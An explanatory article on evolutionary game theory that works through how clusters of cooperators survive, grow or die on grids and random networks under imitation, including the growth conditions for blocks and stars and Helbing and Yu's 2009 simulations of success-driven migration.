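# How clusters of cooperators grow, merge and take over a network by imitation

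## What game do the players play, and what does it mean to imitate on a network?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread through a population whose members tend to copy what has worked well for others. One of its oldest puzzles is why cooperation persists. A cooperator gives up some of its own payoff to benefit its neighbours, while a defector accepts the benefit and gives up nothing. Defectors therefore tend to earn more and be imitated more, and in the simplest models cooperation disappears.

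Cooperation can survive, and sometimes spread, when each player deals only with a few neighbours on a grid or a network. Cooperators who are grouped together mostly help one another. If that leaves them better off than the defectors around them, those defectors copy them and the group grows. A group of cooperators connected to one another through other cooperators is called a cluster. In 1992 the theoretical biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May described how clusters allow cooperation to survive on a grid. In 2009 Dirk Helbing and Wenjian Yu, at ETH Zurich, simulated a population of defectors in which one small cluster, formed by chance, was enough to turn most of the others into cooperators.

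### The prisoner's dilemma and two relatives

The usual game in these models is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns R (the reward) if both cooperate and P (the punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T (the temptation) and the cooperator earns S (the sucker's payoff). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions* (Helbing and Yu, 2009) uses the values below, where each entry is the payoff of the player on the left.

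| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R = 1 | S = 0 |
| **Player defects** | T = 1.3 | P = 0.1 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 1.3 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 0.1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, yet two defectors get 0.1 each, while two cooperators get 1 each. Theorists often add the condition 2R > T + S, which these numbers meet (2 > 1.3). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), this condition matters when the same pair plays repeatedly, because without it the two could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

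Small changes to the table produce different games. Raising S above P, say to 0.2, gives a snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. The name comes from a story, retold in *Evolution of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas on Complex Networks*, about two people whose car is stuck behind a snowdrift. Either would rather shovel alone than never get home. Lowering T below R instead, say to 0.8, gives a stag hunt, in which the best reply is to do what the other player does.

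### Why cooperation dies out when everyone meets everyone

Take a very large population in which any player is equally likely to meet any other. Now and then a player looks at someone picked at random and, if that person earned more, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The economist Karl Schlag showed in 1998 that this habit, added up over the whole population, produces the replicator equation, which theorists also use to describe natural selection. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, give it in a form that amounts to this:

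dx/dt = x · (1 − x) · (C − D)

Here x is the share of cooperators, and C and D are the average payoffs of a cooperator and a defector. The sign of C − D determines whether cooperation spreads or declines. The product x · (1 − x) is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when one strategy has disappeared, since nobody can copy a strategy that nobody plays.

With the payoffs in the table, a cooperator earns x per game on average and a defector earns 1.3x + 0.1(1 − x), where x is the fraction of the population that cooperates. The difference C − D is −0.1 − 0.2x, which is negative for every possible x. If half the population cooperates at first, cooperators average 0.5 and defectors 0.7, so some cooperators switch. With fewer cooperators to play against, everyone's payoff falls, but defectors are still ahead, so cooperators keep switching. At the end nearly everyone earns 0.1,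 far less than at the start, even though no player ever copied anyone who was doing worse.

The other two games end differently. In the snowdrift game, with S at 0.2, cooperators and defectors earn the same when a quarter of the players cooperate, and the population settles there from any mixed start. In the stag hunt, with T at 0.8, they earn the same when a third cooperate, but that balance is unstable. The population ends up all cooperators if it starts above a third and all defectors if it starts below.

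Playing more games per round doesn't stop cooperation from declining in the prisoner's dilemma. *Evolutionary games on graphs* (Szabó and Fáth, 2007) derives the same decline for players who meet any number of randomly chosen partners, because cooperators and defectors draw their partners from the same pool. If cooperators met cooperators more often than defectors do, C could exceed D even though defecting is always the better reply. A fixed set of neighbours makes this possible.

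### Neighbours, and one round of play

On a square grid, each player occupies one site. Its neighbours are either the four players directly above, below, left and right, or those four plus the four diagonal ones. Modellers often join opposite edges of the grid so that every site has the same number of neighbours. Helbing and Yu used four neighbours and left half the sites empty. A general network is a set of players with links between some pairs of them, and a player's neighbours are the ones it is linked to. Some players can then have many more neighbours than others, and because payoffs add up, a player with many links can earn a lot simply by playing many games.

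In each round, every player plays the game once with each neighbour, taking the same action towards all of them, and adds up its payoffs. It then compares its total with its neighbours' totals and may copy the strategy of one of them. In some models all players do this at once, and in others, including Helbing and Yu's, they take turns in random order. The players don't work out a best reply, remember who did what, or punish anyone.

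Suppose each player has four neighbours and the payoffs are those in the table. A cooperator with three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour earns 3. If the defector has no other cooperating neighbours, it earns 1.3 from its game with the cooperator and 0.1 from each of its other three games, for a total of 1.6. The defector earns more than the cooperator in the game between them but has a lower total, because the cooperator's other neighbours all cooperate. Since a neighbour's total depends on its own neighbours, players two steps away affect what a player does next. Nowak (2006) points out in *Evolutionary Dynamics* that on a grid where each site has eight neighbours, the fate of one site depends on 25 sites.

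### Two rules for copying

Under best-neighbour imitation, a player copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did. Roca and colleagues call this unconditional imitation. Chance matters only in breaking ties, so the defector that earned 1.6 is certain to switch to cooperation if none of its defecting neighbours earned more than 3.

Under probabilistic imitation, a player picks one neighbour at random and copies it with a probability that rises with the difference in payoff. The most common version borrows a formula from physics, the Fermi function. If A is the player's own total and B the neighbour's, the probability of copying is

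p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − A)/K))

The larger the positive number K, the less copying depends on payoff. When K is close to zero, a player almost always copies a neighbour with a higher payoff and almost never copies one with a lower payoff. When K is very large, the choice is close to a coin toss.

Suppose the defector earns 1.6, the cooperator earns 3, and K = 0.4, a value that Szabó and Fáth use for the four-neighbour grid. The difference of 1.4 divided by 0.4 is 3.5, which gives p = 0.97 as the probability that the defector copies the cooperator when it looks at it. If the cooperator looks at the defector instead, it copies with probability 0.03, so mistakes are possible but rare. With K = 4, the first probability would drop to 0.59. Only one of the defector's four neighbours cooperates, so the defector looks at that neighbour only a quarter of the time, and its chance of switching in any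 one turn is about 24 percent. Under best-neighbour imitation, the same defector switches at once. Differences like this affect whole populations. Roca and colleagues found that the benefit of a grid for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depends much more on the choice of rule than earlier work had suggested.

### What Nowak and May found in 1992

Nowak and May put unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid and had them all copy their highest-scoring neighbour at the same time. They set R = 1 and S = P = 0, which left only T to vary. This is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, since both actions earn nothing against a defector, but they found the same qualitative behaviour when S was slightly below P. In their best-known runs each player also played one game against itself, which helps cooperators a little because a cooperator gains a point from it and a defector gains none.

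The replicator equation predicts that all of these populations end in defection, but on the grid many did not. *Part III. Spatial interactions on a grid*, a chapter in a modelling textbook, repeats one of the runs with T = 1.85 and cooperators on 90 percent of the sites at the start. Clusters of cooperators and of defectors expand, collide and break apart without settling down, and the share of cooperators ends up fluctuating around 0.318.

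Cooperators survive by clustering. A lone cooperator among defectors earns nothing and disappears after one round, as Nowak notes in his later book. Cooperators in a cluster earn from one another, and according to EvoLudo, a set of interactive tutorials by Christoph Hauert, they survive because the gains inside the cluster outweigh the losses along its boundary.

Unlike cooperators, defectors earn less when they cluster. A single defector among cooperators earns more than anyone nearby, so its neighbours copy it, which leaves it with no cooperators to exploit. Szabó and Fáth describe what happens for T between 1 and 1.4 on a grid where each player plays its eight neighbours but not itself. The defector grows into a block of nine, the block shrinks back to one, and the cycle repeats, so defection never spreads beyond that block.

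All this depends heavily on how large the temptation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows three runs of a grid model, in all of which defecting is the better reply to any single opponent:

- With T = 2.8 and R = 1.1, everyone is defecting by the sixth generation.
- With T = 1.2 and R = 1.1, cooperators and defectors settle into a pattern that flickers between two states.
- With T = 1.61 and R = 1.01, each side keeps invading the other's territory and nothing settles.

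### Surviving is less than taking over

When researchers write that a grid "promotes" cooperation, they usually mean that the final share of cooperators is higher than in a population where everyone meets everyone. For the prisoner's dilemma that benchmark is zero, so a stable one-third share of cooperators counts as promoting cooperation, and so do a few scattered clusters that never grow. A takeover is a much stronger result, in which cooperation spreads from clusters until nearly the whole population cooperates.

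Nowak gives an example of how a cluster can survive without growing, using eight neighbours, best-neighbour imitation and no game against oneself. A square of nine cooperators starts in a world of defectors. If T is below 1.5, the square grows in every direction each round. If T is between 5/3 and 8/3, it survives but never gains or loses a site. Above 8/3, it disappears in two rounds. A cluster large and compact enough to grow is called a seed cluster, and whether a cluster qualifies depends on the payoffs as well as its shape.

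When the same model starts from a random arrangement, only clusters of cooperators can keep growing if T is below 1.6. Cooperators then dominate, but thin lines or isolated spots of defectors remain, which is why the definition of a takeover includes "nearly". When T is between 1.6 and 5/3, clusters of both kinds can grow, and the share of cooperators stays around 30 percent. Outside that range, the final share depends strongly on the starting arrangement. One reason, according to Szabó and Fáth, is that when there are fewer cooperators at the start, chance is less likely to have put enough of them side by side.

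In some models of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators can survive but cannot take over. Szabó and Fáth report such a case for the four-neighbour grid under the Fermi rule with K = 0.4, again with R = 1 and S = P = 0. Cooperators and defectors coexist while T lies between about 0.952 and 1.073. Full cooperation requires T below 0.952, where T is smaller than R and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

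Helbing and Yu got both outcomes from the payoffs in the table above. When players could only imitate, and strategies never changed at random, a population that began half cooperative quickly lost cooperators and then stopped changing, with some cooperators left in small clusters. In another simulation, players could also move to better sites, everyone began as a defector, and strategies and positions occasionally changed at random. Defection prevailed for almost 20,000 rounds. Then a few neighbouring players happened to become cooperators at about the same time, and cooperators soon became a large majority.

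## When does a defector at the border of a cluster switch?

Under best-neighbour imitation, a defector switches when the player with the highest total payoff among itself and its neighbours is a cooperator. We can therefore predict whether a cluster grows by comparing the total payoffs of a few players on either side of its border.

Suppose the best-earning cooperator in the neighbourhood has n1 cooperating and n2 defecting neighbours, and the best-earning defector has n3 cooperating and n4 defecting neighbours. In the form that Helbing and Yu give it, the condition for the player to cooperate in the next round is

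n1·R + n2·S > n3·T + n4·P

If the inequality points the other way, the player defects. In the examples below, a player keeps its strategy after a tie. Each arrangement of cooperators and defectors has its own four counts, and therefore its own combination of payoffs at which the outcome changes. The outcome stays the same between two such points, so the final share of cooperators tends to move in steps as T rises. Schweitzer, Behera and Mühlenbein used this kind of local analysis in *Evolution of Cooperation in a Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* to divide the game into five regimes, ranging from complete invasion by defectors to a majority of cooperators in large domains.

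### Four neighbours: edges, corners and lone defectors

On a full grid where each player has four neighbours, with T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0, a defector at a straight border with cooperators switches. The cooperator it faces earns 3R + S = 3, while the defector earns T + 3P = 1.6. The defectors to its left and right also earn 1.6, and the one behind it earns 4P = 0.4. The cooperator's 3 is the highest of these totals, so the defector copies it. The cooperator on the edge doesn't switch, because the cooperator behind it earns 4. If everyone updates at once, the whole edge moves forward one row each round, because the new edge has the same payoffs as the old one.

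At the same payoffs that move the cluster's border outwards, a single defector inside the cluster earns 4T = 5.2 from its four cooperating neighbours. Those neighbours earn 3 each, and no cooperator anywhere earns more than 4, so all four switch to defection.

Each of the four new defectors has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so it earns 3T + P = 4.0, exactly as much as a cooperator whose neighbours all cooperate. Because of this tie, defection on a full grid stops at these five players, but it would spread further if T were slightly higher. In a small cluster, or one with gaps, many cooperators have no neighbour that earns 4, so the defectors' 4.0 is the highest total near them.

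A defector at the border of a cluster can switch only if it touches one or two cooperators. A cooperator next to a defector has at most three cooperating neighbours, so it earns at most 3. A defector earns 1.6 if it touches one cooperator and 2.8 if it touches two, so it can switch if the cooperators beside it earn enough. A defector that touches three or four cooperators earns 4.0 or 5.2, which is more than any cooperator beside it can earn, so it cannot switch.

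Corners are harder to extend than edges. With P = 0 and R still 1, a cooperator at the corner of a block has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2 + 2S, compared with 3 + S on the edge. A defector facing either of them earns T. *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002) gives T < 2 + 2S as the condition for a block of 2×2 or larger to grow at its corners.

A block can meet the edge condition but fail the corner condition. With S = −0.4 and T = 1.4, an edge cooperator earns 2.6 and the defector facing it earns 1.4, so the edge advances. A corner cooperator earns only 1.2, so the defectors beside it keep defecting. Each new row is then one site shorter at each end than the row behind it, and a large square block grows into a diamond and stops. Hauert found that clusters with only diagonal borders neither grow nor shrink when T is between 1 and 2. A defector on a diagonal border touches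 two cooperators and earns 2T, which is less than the 4 earned by a cooperator further in when T is below 2.

### Eight neighbours: the 3×3 block

With eight neighbours, a defector facing a straight edge touches three cooperators instead of one, so the border is harder to move. *Topological Traps in Evolutionary Games* (Segovia-Martin, 2026) calculates the payoffs for the same 3×3 block of cooperators in a world of defectors, with R = 1 and S = P = 0. These payoffs depend only on how many cooperators each player touches.

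| Player | Cooperators it touches | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator in the centre | 8 | 8 |
| Cooperator in the middle of a side | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperator at a corner | 3 | 3 |
| Defector facing the middle of a side | 3 | 3T |
| Defector facing a side next to a corner | 2 | 2T |
| Defector diagonally off a corner | 1 | T |

If T is below 5/3, the best-placed defector earns less than 5. The three defectors along each side all touch the cooperator in the middle of that side, which earns 5, so all three switch, and the block gains twelve members. The four defectors diagonally off the corners each touch only one cooperator, which earns 3, and they also touch defectors that earn 2T, so they switch only if T is below 3/2. *Spatial Games*, a chapter of Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006), shows that when T is between 3/2 and 5/3, the block becomes a 5×5 square without its corners and then continues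 to grow.

When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, the block does not change. No defector switches, because a defector with a total of 3T does at least as well as the best cooperator it can see. Some of the eight cooperators on the rim touch defectors that earn more than they do, but none of them switch. They all also touch the centre, which earns 8, the highest total in their neighbourhood.

When T is above 8/3, 3T exceeds 8 and the whole rim defects in one round. The centre keeps cooperating because its neighbours all earned less than it did. It is now a lone cooperator and earns nothing in the next round, so it switches too, and the block is gone after two rounds.

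### The smallest clusters that grow

Each member of a 2×2 block of cooperators earns 3 and the best defector outside earns 2T, so the block grows if T is below 3/2. Above that it dies at once, because it has no centre cell surrounded only by cooperators. There is therefore no range of T in which the block survives without growing.

Six cooperators in a 2×3 rectangle do better. The two in the middle touch all the others and earn 5 each, while the defectors facing them earn 3T. The rectangle therefore grows along its long sides for T up to 5/3, but it too dies out above that. Nowak lists it with the 3×3 block among the clusters that can start an expansion through a population of defectors.

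Groups of three or fewer cooperators always lose, as Kitts, Leal and colleagues observed in their simulations in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* (2016). Three cooperators earn at most 2 each, while some defector always has at least two of them as neighbors and so earns at least 2T.

The number of cooperators alone is not enough to predict what will happen. *Analysis of these models*, from the same modelling textbook as the grid runs described earlier, runs three simulations of Nowak and May's model, each with T = 1.15 and four initial cooperators.

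- In a square, the cooperators earn at least 3 each and the best defector earns 2.3. Cooperation takes over the whole grid.
- In a straight line, the defectors alongside the middle touch three cooperators and earn 3.45, while no cooperator earns more than 3. Everyone defects after one round.
- In an L, the defector in the crook touches all four cooperators and earns 4.6, more than any of them, so all four switch. On the far side, out of that defector's reach, some defectors copy the cooperators. The result is a small group that travels across the grid indefinitely without taking it over.

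McAvity, Bristow and colleagues (2011), in *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation*, point out that a block larger than 3×3 has the same thresholds for survival and expansion as the 3×3 block, because the payoffs at its edge and in its interior are the same as in the smaller block.

For this reason Hauert uses the fate of a single 3×3 cluster as a rule of thumb for the whole grid. In simulations on a 51×51 grid that began with 20 percent cooperators, the boundary between mostly defecting and mostly cooperating populations roughly followed the growth conditions. The boundary was sharpest under best-neighbour imitation and blurrier when copying involved chance. With 80 percent cooperators at the start, the conditions mattered less, except in a small region of payoff values that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Starting with many cooperators also makes it likely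 that, in the first few rounds, some will form blocks that can survive but not grow. Hauert found that even a little randomness in copying wiped out these blocks.

### The edge condition for any payoffs

The arithmetic of the 3×3 block carries over to straight edges of any length. An edge cooperator with eight neighbours touches five cooperators and three defectors, and the defector facing it touches three cooperators and five defectors. The edge therefore advances if

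5R + 3S > 3T + 5P

With R = 1 and P = 0 this becomes 5 + 3S > 3T, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) state it in *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation*. Hauert writes the same inequality as T < S + 5/3. If it does not hold, the edge of the cluster stays where it is.

The payoffs from the four-neighbour example pass the test, since the cooperator earns 5 and the defector earns 4.4. The best-known prisoner's dilemma payoffs, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, fail it because a cooperator on the edge would earn 15 and the defector facing it 20.

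Kitts and colleagues describe the payoffs with three differences, which make the edge condition easier to interpret. Greed is T − R, the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Fear is P − S, the loss from cooperating with a defector. The value of exchange is R − P. The edge condition holds when greed and fear add up to less than two thirds of the value of exchange. They fix that value at 8, so the sum must be below about 5.33.

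One of the simulations lies right at this limit. With greed at 3.4 and fear at 2.0, the sum is 5.4 and cooperators remain in small enclaves. Lowering fear to 1.9 after the enclaves have formed brings the sum to 5.3, and cooperation spreads widely. Raising fear back to 2.0 doesn't undo the spread.

The irreversibility arises because growing and surviving have different conditions. An edge needs 5R + 3S > 3T + 5P to advance, but a block with an interior survives as long as 8R > 3T + 5P, where 8R is the payoff of a cooperator that touches no defectors. S, the payoff for cooperating with a defector, doesn't appear in the second condition, so lowering it can stop a border from advancing but can't push a smooth one back. Greed affects both conditions. Kitts and colleagues found that raising greed can destroy small clusters, and that lowering it again doesn't bring them back.

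McAvity and colleagues use a version of the game in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give each neighbour a benefit b, so T = b, R = b − c, S = −c and P = 0. An edge cooperator receives five benefits and pays eight costs, so it earns 5b − 8c. The defector facing it earns 3b.

| Cluster | Grows if c/b is below | Survives if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2×2 block | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| 3×3 block, in all directions | 1/8 | 5/8 |
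| 3×3 block, along its sides | 1/4 | 5/8 |

The benefit must therefore be more than four times the cost for a straight edge to advance. In simulations by McAvity and colleagues, about 90 percent of players cooperated when the cost-to-benefit ratio c/b was below 0.25, and cooperation fell sharply above that, as expected from this threshold.

### Why smooth borders do better than ragged ones

A defector can invade a cluster when it earns more than the best cooperator behind the border. With eight neighbours, R = 1 and S = P = 0, that cooperator earns 8 if the cluster is thick enough. The defector's total depends on how many cooperators it touches, which is set by the shape of the border.

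| Cooperators the defector touches | Where this happens | Earns more than 8 if T is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Facing a straight edge | 8/3 |
| 4 | Facing a straight edge, next to a cooperator that sticks out from it | 2 |
| 5 | In a one-site dent in the edge | 8/5 |
| 7 | In a pair of defectors inside the cluster | 8/7 |
| 8 | Alone inside the cluster | 1 |

On a border of this kind, defectors have the fewest cooperators to exploit when the edge is straight, and every irregularity gives some defector more. The defector in the dent, for example, earns 5T, and the best cooperators it touches earn 7. If T is below 7/5, the defector switches and the dent closes. Between 7/5 and 8/5, the dent stays. Above 8/5, the cooperators around it start to defect, and the dent widens.

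The defector at the corner of a large defecting block is in the same position, since it also touches five cooperators. Between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators gain ground along straight lines and lose it at corners and irregular stretches. Nowak attributes the constantly changing patterns in this range to this conflict. As a cluster expands, its border becomes uneven, and defectors regain ground at the uneven parts.

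An exception arises when S is so low that edge cooperators lose a lot from each defecting neighbour. Roca and colleagues study the game with S = −0.7 and T = 1.1. An edge cooperator earns 5 + 3S = 2.9 and the defector facing it earns 3.3, so a straight edge does not move. If one cooperator sticks out from the edge by a single site, the defector beside it along the edge touches four cooperators and earns 4T = 4.4. The edge cooperator facing that defector now has six cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones, so it earns 6 + 2S = 4.6 and the defector switches. The next defector along the edge is then in the same position, and the row fills up one site at a time.

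In general, a row fills in this way if 6 + 2S > 4T. When S is below −1/3, this condition is easier to satisfy than the one for a straight edge. Best-neighbour imitation alone never makes a straight edge irregular, but if players sometimes follow a less exact rule, irregularities appear and a frozen border can start to move.

### How a stray cooperator can stop a cluster from growing

Cooperators outside a cluster can harm it. Suppose a 3×3 block is growing at T = 1.4. The defector facing the middle of a side earns 4.2, less than the 5 of the cooperator it faces, so it would switch. But if a lone cooperator stands on its other side, the defector touches four cooperators and earns 5.6. It then stays a defector, and so do the defectors to its left and right, because 5.6 is the highest total they can see.

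The stray cooperator earns nothing and defects in the next round, so by itself it delays that side of the block by one round. After a random start, though, stray cooperators are everywhere, and they interfere when clusters are smallest.

When T is between 5/3 and 8/3, stray cooperators can destroy a 3×3 block of cooperators that would otherwise stay the same size. At T = 1.7, two strays next to the same defector at the block's border raise its total from 5.1 to 8.5, which is more than the centre of the block earns. The three cooperators in the block that touch this defector then switch. None of the remaining six is surrounded by cooperators, and they all switch in the following round. Kitts and colleagues therefore say that a block of 3×3 or more is certain to survive only if it has no defectors inside it and no "satellite" cooperators near its edge.

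### Stars on a random network

On a grid, two neighbours of a player are often neighbours of each other, and these small loops make compact blocks possible. Segovia-Martin compares the grid with a random network in which everyone also has eight neighbours but small loops are rare. A player's neighbours there are usually not linked to each other, so the natural cluster is a star, made up of a central cooperator and its cooperating neighbours.

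Let the centre have m cooperating neighbours. With R = 1 and S = P = 0, it earns m. A defector linked to the centre earns qT, where q is the number of cooperators it touches, including the centre. If its other neighbours earn little, it switches when

m > qT

When the centre is the only cooperator the defector touches, q is 1. Three cooperating neighbours are then enough for any T below 3, and the centre converts all its remaining neighbours in one round. A stray cooperator on the defector's other side raises q to 2, so the requirement becomes m > 2T, and a centre with three cooperating neighbours can convert the defector only if T is below 1.5. Each missing member of the star has seven neighbours besides the centre, so a stray can interfere from many places.

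A complete star with no other cooperators around it survives for any T below 8. Its centre earns 8, an outer cooperator would defect only if a neighbouring defector earned more than that, and those defectors earn T. But the star doesn't grow, because an outer cooperator earns only 1, from the centre, which is less than the T that its defecting neighbours earn.

A stray cooperator can help if it is linked to an outer member of the star rather than to a defector next to the centre. The outer member then earns 2, which is more than its defecting neighbours earn if T is below 2 and they touch no other cooperators. Those neighbours switch to cooperation, and the outer member becomes a second centre. The result is a pair of joined stars with fourteen outer cooperators, which Segovia-Martin found to be one of the two most common clusters left on the random network at high T. The outer cooperators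 again earn 1 each, so growth stops there too.

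## What did Helbing and Yu find in 2009?

The calculations so far start with a cluster already in place, among players who never move. Helbing and Yu asked whether a growing cluster could form by itself among defectors, and whether it could last while strategies kept changing at random, nearly always to defection. They found that it could do both, provided that players also move to places where they earn more.

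### One turn in the model

Each site of the grid holds at most one player. Half or about four fifths of the sites are empty, depending on the simulation. Each player plays one game with each neighbour on the four adjacent sites, so a player with no neighbours earns nothing. The payoffs are again T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

Players take turns in random order. Each turn has two steps:

1. The player looks at every empty site in a square that extends M sites in each direction, and works out what it would earn there with its present strategy. If the best of these sites pays more than its own, it moves there, choosing the closest if several pay the same.
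2. The player then follows best-neighbour imitation. With probability r, however, it copies nobody and draws a strategy at random, cooperating with probability q and defecting otherwise.

Helbing and Yu call the first step success-driven migration. When M is 0, nobody moves and only the second step remains. When M is 5, the square contains 120 sites besides the player's own, so on a half-empty grid the player has about 60 empty sites to choose from.

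Helbing and Yu set both r and q to 0.05, so 5 percent of turns end in a random draw of strategy, and 19 out of 20 draws produce a defector. In any one turn, a defector has a 0.25 percent chance of becoming a cooperator this way, while a cooperator has a 4.75 percent chance of becoming a defector. They also tried random relocation, in which a player moves with probability r to any empty site on the grid, regardless of the payoff there. Their harshest setting combines random strategies with random relocation.

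Moving does not obviously help cooperators. An empty site next to two cooperators is worth 2 to a cooperator and 2.6 to a defector, so defectors have more reason to move there.

### Imitation alone, migration alone, and both

Helbing and Yu first compared three versions of the model on a 49×49 grid, starting with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors. The table shows each version after 200 rounds, with M = 5 in those that let players move.

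| | No random changes | Random strategy changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation alone** | A few small clusters of cooperators survive | Almost everyone defects |
| **Migration alone** | Small clusters of cooperators form, with defectors mostly at their edges | Large clusters of defectors form |
| **Both** | Clusters of cooperators grow, then stop changing | Clusters of cooperators persist and keep changing shape |

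With migration alone, nobody copies anyone, so only the random draws change strategies. The share of cooperators therefore moves towards 5 percent, whatever it was at the start. The 95 percent who defect gather in groups because P is positive, which means defectors earn a little from one another.

Random changes ruin cooperation in both of the simpler versions but not in the combined one. In *Game Theoretical Interactions of Moving Agents*, Yu and Helbing (2009) found the same with three other kinds of disturbance on a grid with 40 percent empty sites. Some players either swapped places with a neighbouring site, changed to the opposite strategy, or disappeared while new ones arrived elsewhere. When these disturbances affected 2 percent of players per round, swapping places and replacing players left more cooperators than no disturbance did.

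Their explanation is that an undisturbed population soon reaches an arrangement that nobody can improve by moving or copying, even though a better one exists, and that small shocks can push the population out of it. However, the comparison somewhat favors cooperation, because half of the newly arriving players were cooperators. In the other paper, only one random draw in 20 produced a cooperator.

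### One defector inside a cluster

On a full grid with these payoffs, a single defector among cooperators converts its four neighbours, and defection then spreads no further. Helbing and Yu made the test harder by adding random strategy changes. They placed 481 players in a round patch on an otherwise empty 49×49 grid, all cooperators except one defector in the centre. About 24 players drew a new strategy each round, so new defectors kept appearing inside the patch.

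When players could only imitate, defection spread to the edge of the patch. The few cooperators left after 200 rounds came from the random draws.

When players could also move up to five sites, defection spread at first in the same way. Once it came near the edge of the patch, cooperators there began to leave for empty sites where they would have more cooperating neighbours. The patch split into several smaller clusters, with the defectors at their borders. There the defectors usually had only one or two cooperating neighbours, so few that many of them switched to cooperating.

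A defector could move into a gap inside one of the new clusters, where it would earn up to 5.2. Helbing and Yu give several reasons why this does not undo the process. As long as most players within reach of a gap are cooperators, a cooperator is more likely to fill it. Two cooperators also attract each other, and they gain a total of 2R = 2 from meeting. A cooperator and a defector gain only T + S = 1.3, all of which goes to the defector, so the cooperator has no reason to stay.

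A defector that enters a cluster causes other players to switch strategy or leave, which soon destroys the neighbourhood that attracted it, whereas a cooperator that joins makes the cluster more stable. Cooperative neighbourhoods therefore last longer, on average, than any one player keeps the same strategy or position.

### Starting with defectors only

The best-known simulation starts with no cooperators, only a round patch of defectors like the one imitation had left behind in the previous test. Helbing and Yu applied both random strategies and random relocation. As in that test, there are 481 players, so about four fifths of the grid is empty.

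Random relocation soon scattered the defectors over the grid. Each defector had a 0.25 percent chance per round of becoming a cooperator, so slightly more than one changed in an average round. Almost 20,000 rounds passed, and more than 20,000 such changes must have occurred, before a few happened in the same place at about the same time and cooperation took off.

Because of the payoffs, a few cooperators can succeed where one or two fail. A lone cooperator earns nothing. Two adjacent cooperators earn 1 each, but a defector next to either of them earns at least 1.3, so the cooperator copies it. In a 2×2 block, each cooperator earns 2. A defector beside the block has only one cooperating neighbor and earns at most 1.6, so it switches to cooperation.

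Migration then brings new members to the block. A scattered defector earns at most 0.4 but would earn at least 1.3 next to the block, so any defector within five sites that finds a free place there moves in. In the second step of the same turn, it becomes a cooperator because it has a cooperating neighbour that earns 2. Once the block has an irregular edge, however, a defector in a notch that touches two cooperators earns 2.6 or more, and it keeps defecting until one of them earns more.

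A small block is still fragile, because in each round there is at least an 18 percent chance that a random change hits one of its four members. It has to recruit faster than it loses members, which is why Helbing and Yu call the successful cluster "supercritical". The movement they recorded fits this account. Few players moved for their own advantage before the outbreak of cooperation. The total distance moved peaked during the outbreak, then settled at an intermediate level as cooperators kept avoiding defectors and regrouping.

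The wait before cooperation breaks out depends mostly on chance. In 50 simulations the outbreak came at widely different times, but every population ended up with a high level of cooperation. More randomness shortened the wait, and with r at 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0.05, the outbreak often took less than 200 rounds. Part of the reason must be that a seed cluster forms only when several neighbours happen to become cooperators at once. If r is four times as high and q stays the same, each defector is four times as likely to become a cooperator at random in a given round, and three particular neighbours are 64 times as likely to do so together.

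More randomness lowers the final level of cooperation, because the same draws keep turning cooperators into defectors. The population therefore never becomes entirely cooperative, and "takeover" here means a large majority that constantly loses and regains members.

### How far players can move

Helbing and Yu tested whether these results depended on one set of payoffs by varying P and S while keeping T at 1.3 and R at 1. They used 99×99 grids, half empty, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at the start and both kinds of randomness. They recorded the share of cooperators after 200 rounds, averaged over 50 simulations.

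When nobody could move, cooperators remained a minority for every combination of payoffs that makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They reached a majority only in part of the snowdrift game, where S is above P. With M = 1, the region with a cooperative majority extended into the prisoner's dilemma. This region grew with M = 2, and with M = 5 it covered a considerable part of the prisoner's dilemma. The share of cooperators rose mainly where S was within 0.4 of P and P was below 0.7, and it often more than doubled. Cooperators were still a minority when the punishment for mutual defection was mild, or when cooperating with a defector gave a much lower payoff than defecting against one.

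As the border condition implies, the share of cooperators was roughly constant inside areas bounded by straight lines and changed from one area to the next. Letting players move further changes how often each arrangement occurs, because players with more sites to choose from can find better neighbourhoods, but the lines stay the same.

These simulations began with half the population cooperating, so they show where cooperators can hold or win a majority once there are many of them. They don't show that a population of defectors would turn cooperative everywhere in the same region, let alone within 200 rounds.

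### Why moving players gather in the first place

Helbing also studied the gathering of players mathematically. Helbing (2009), in *Pattern formation, social forces, and diffusion instability in games with success-driven motion*, replaced the grid with a continuous line and the individual players with densities, p1 for cooperators and p2 for defectors. Each density changes for three reasons:

∂p_i/∂t = imitation − ∂/∂x (p_i · ∂E_i/∂x) + D_i · ∂²p_i/∂x²

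The imitation term is a local version of the replicator equation. The second term makes players drift towards higher E_i, the payoff that strategy i would earn at each point. The last term spreads players out through random movement at a rate D_i.

Suppose both strategies are evenly spread along the line. Helbing asked whether a tiny unevenness would fade or grow. For small enough clumps, it grows if either of these conditions holds:

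p1·R + p2·P > D1 + D2

(p1·R − D1)(p2·P − D2) < p1·p2·S·T

In the first condition, the left side measures how strongly players are drawn to others of their own kind, and the right side measures how strongly random movement disperses them. With half the players cooperating and the payoffs used above, the left side is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, so clumps form if D1 + D2 is less than 0.55. If everybody defects, the left side is 0.1, and any clumps that form consist of defectors. Some cooperators must exist before they can gather, and in the grid model the random draws provide them.

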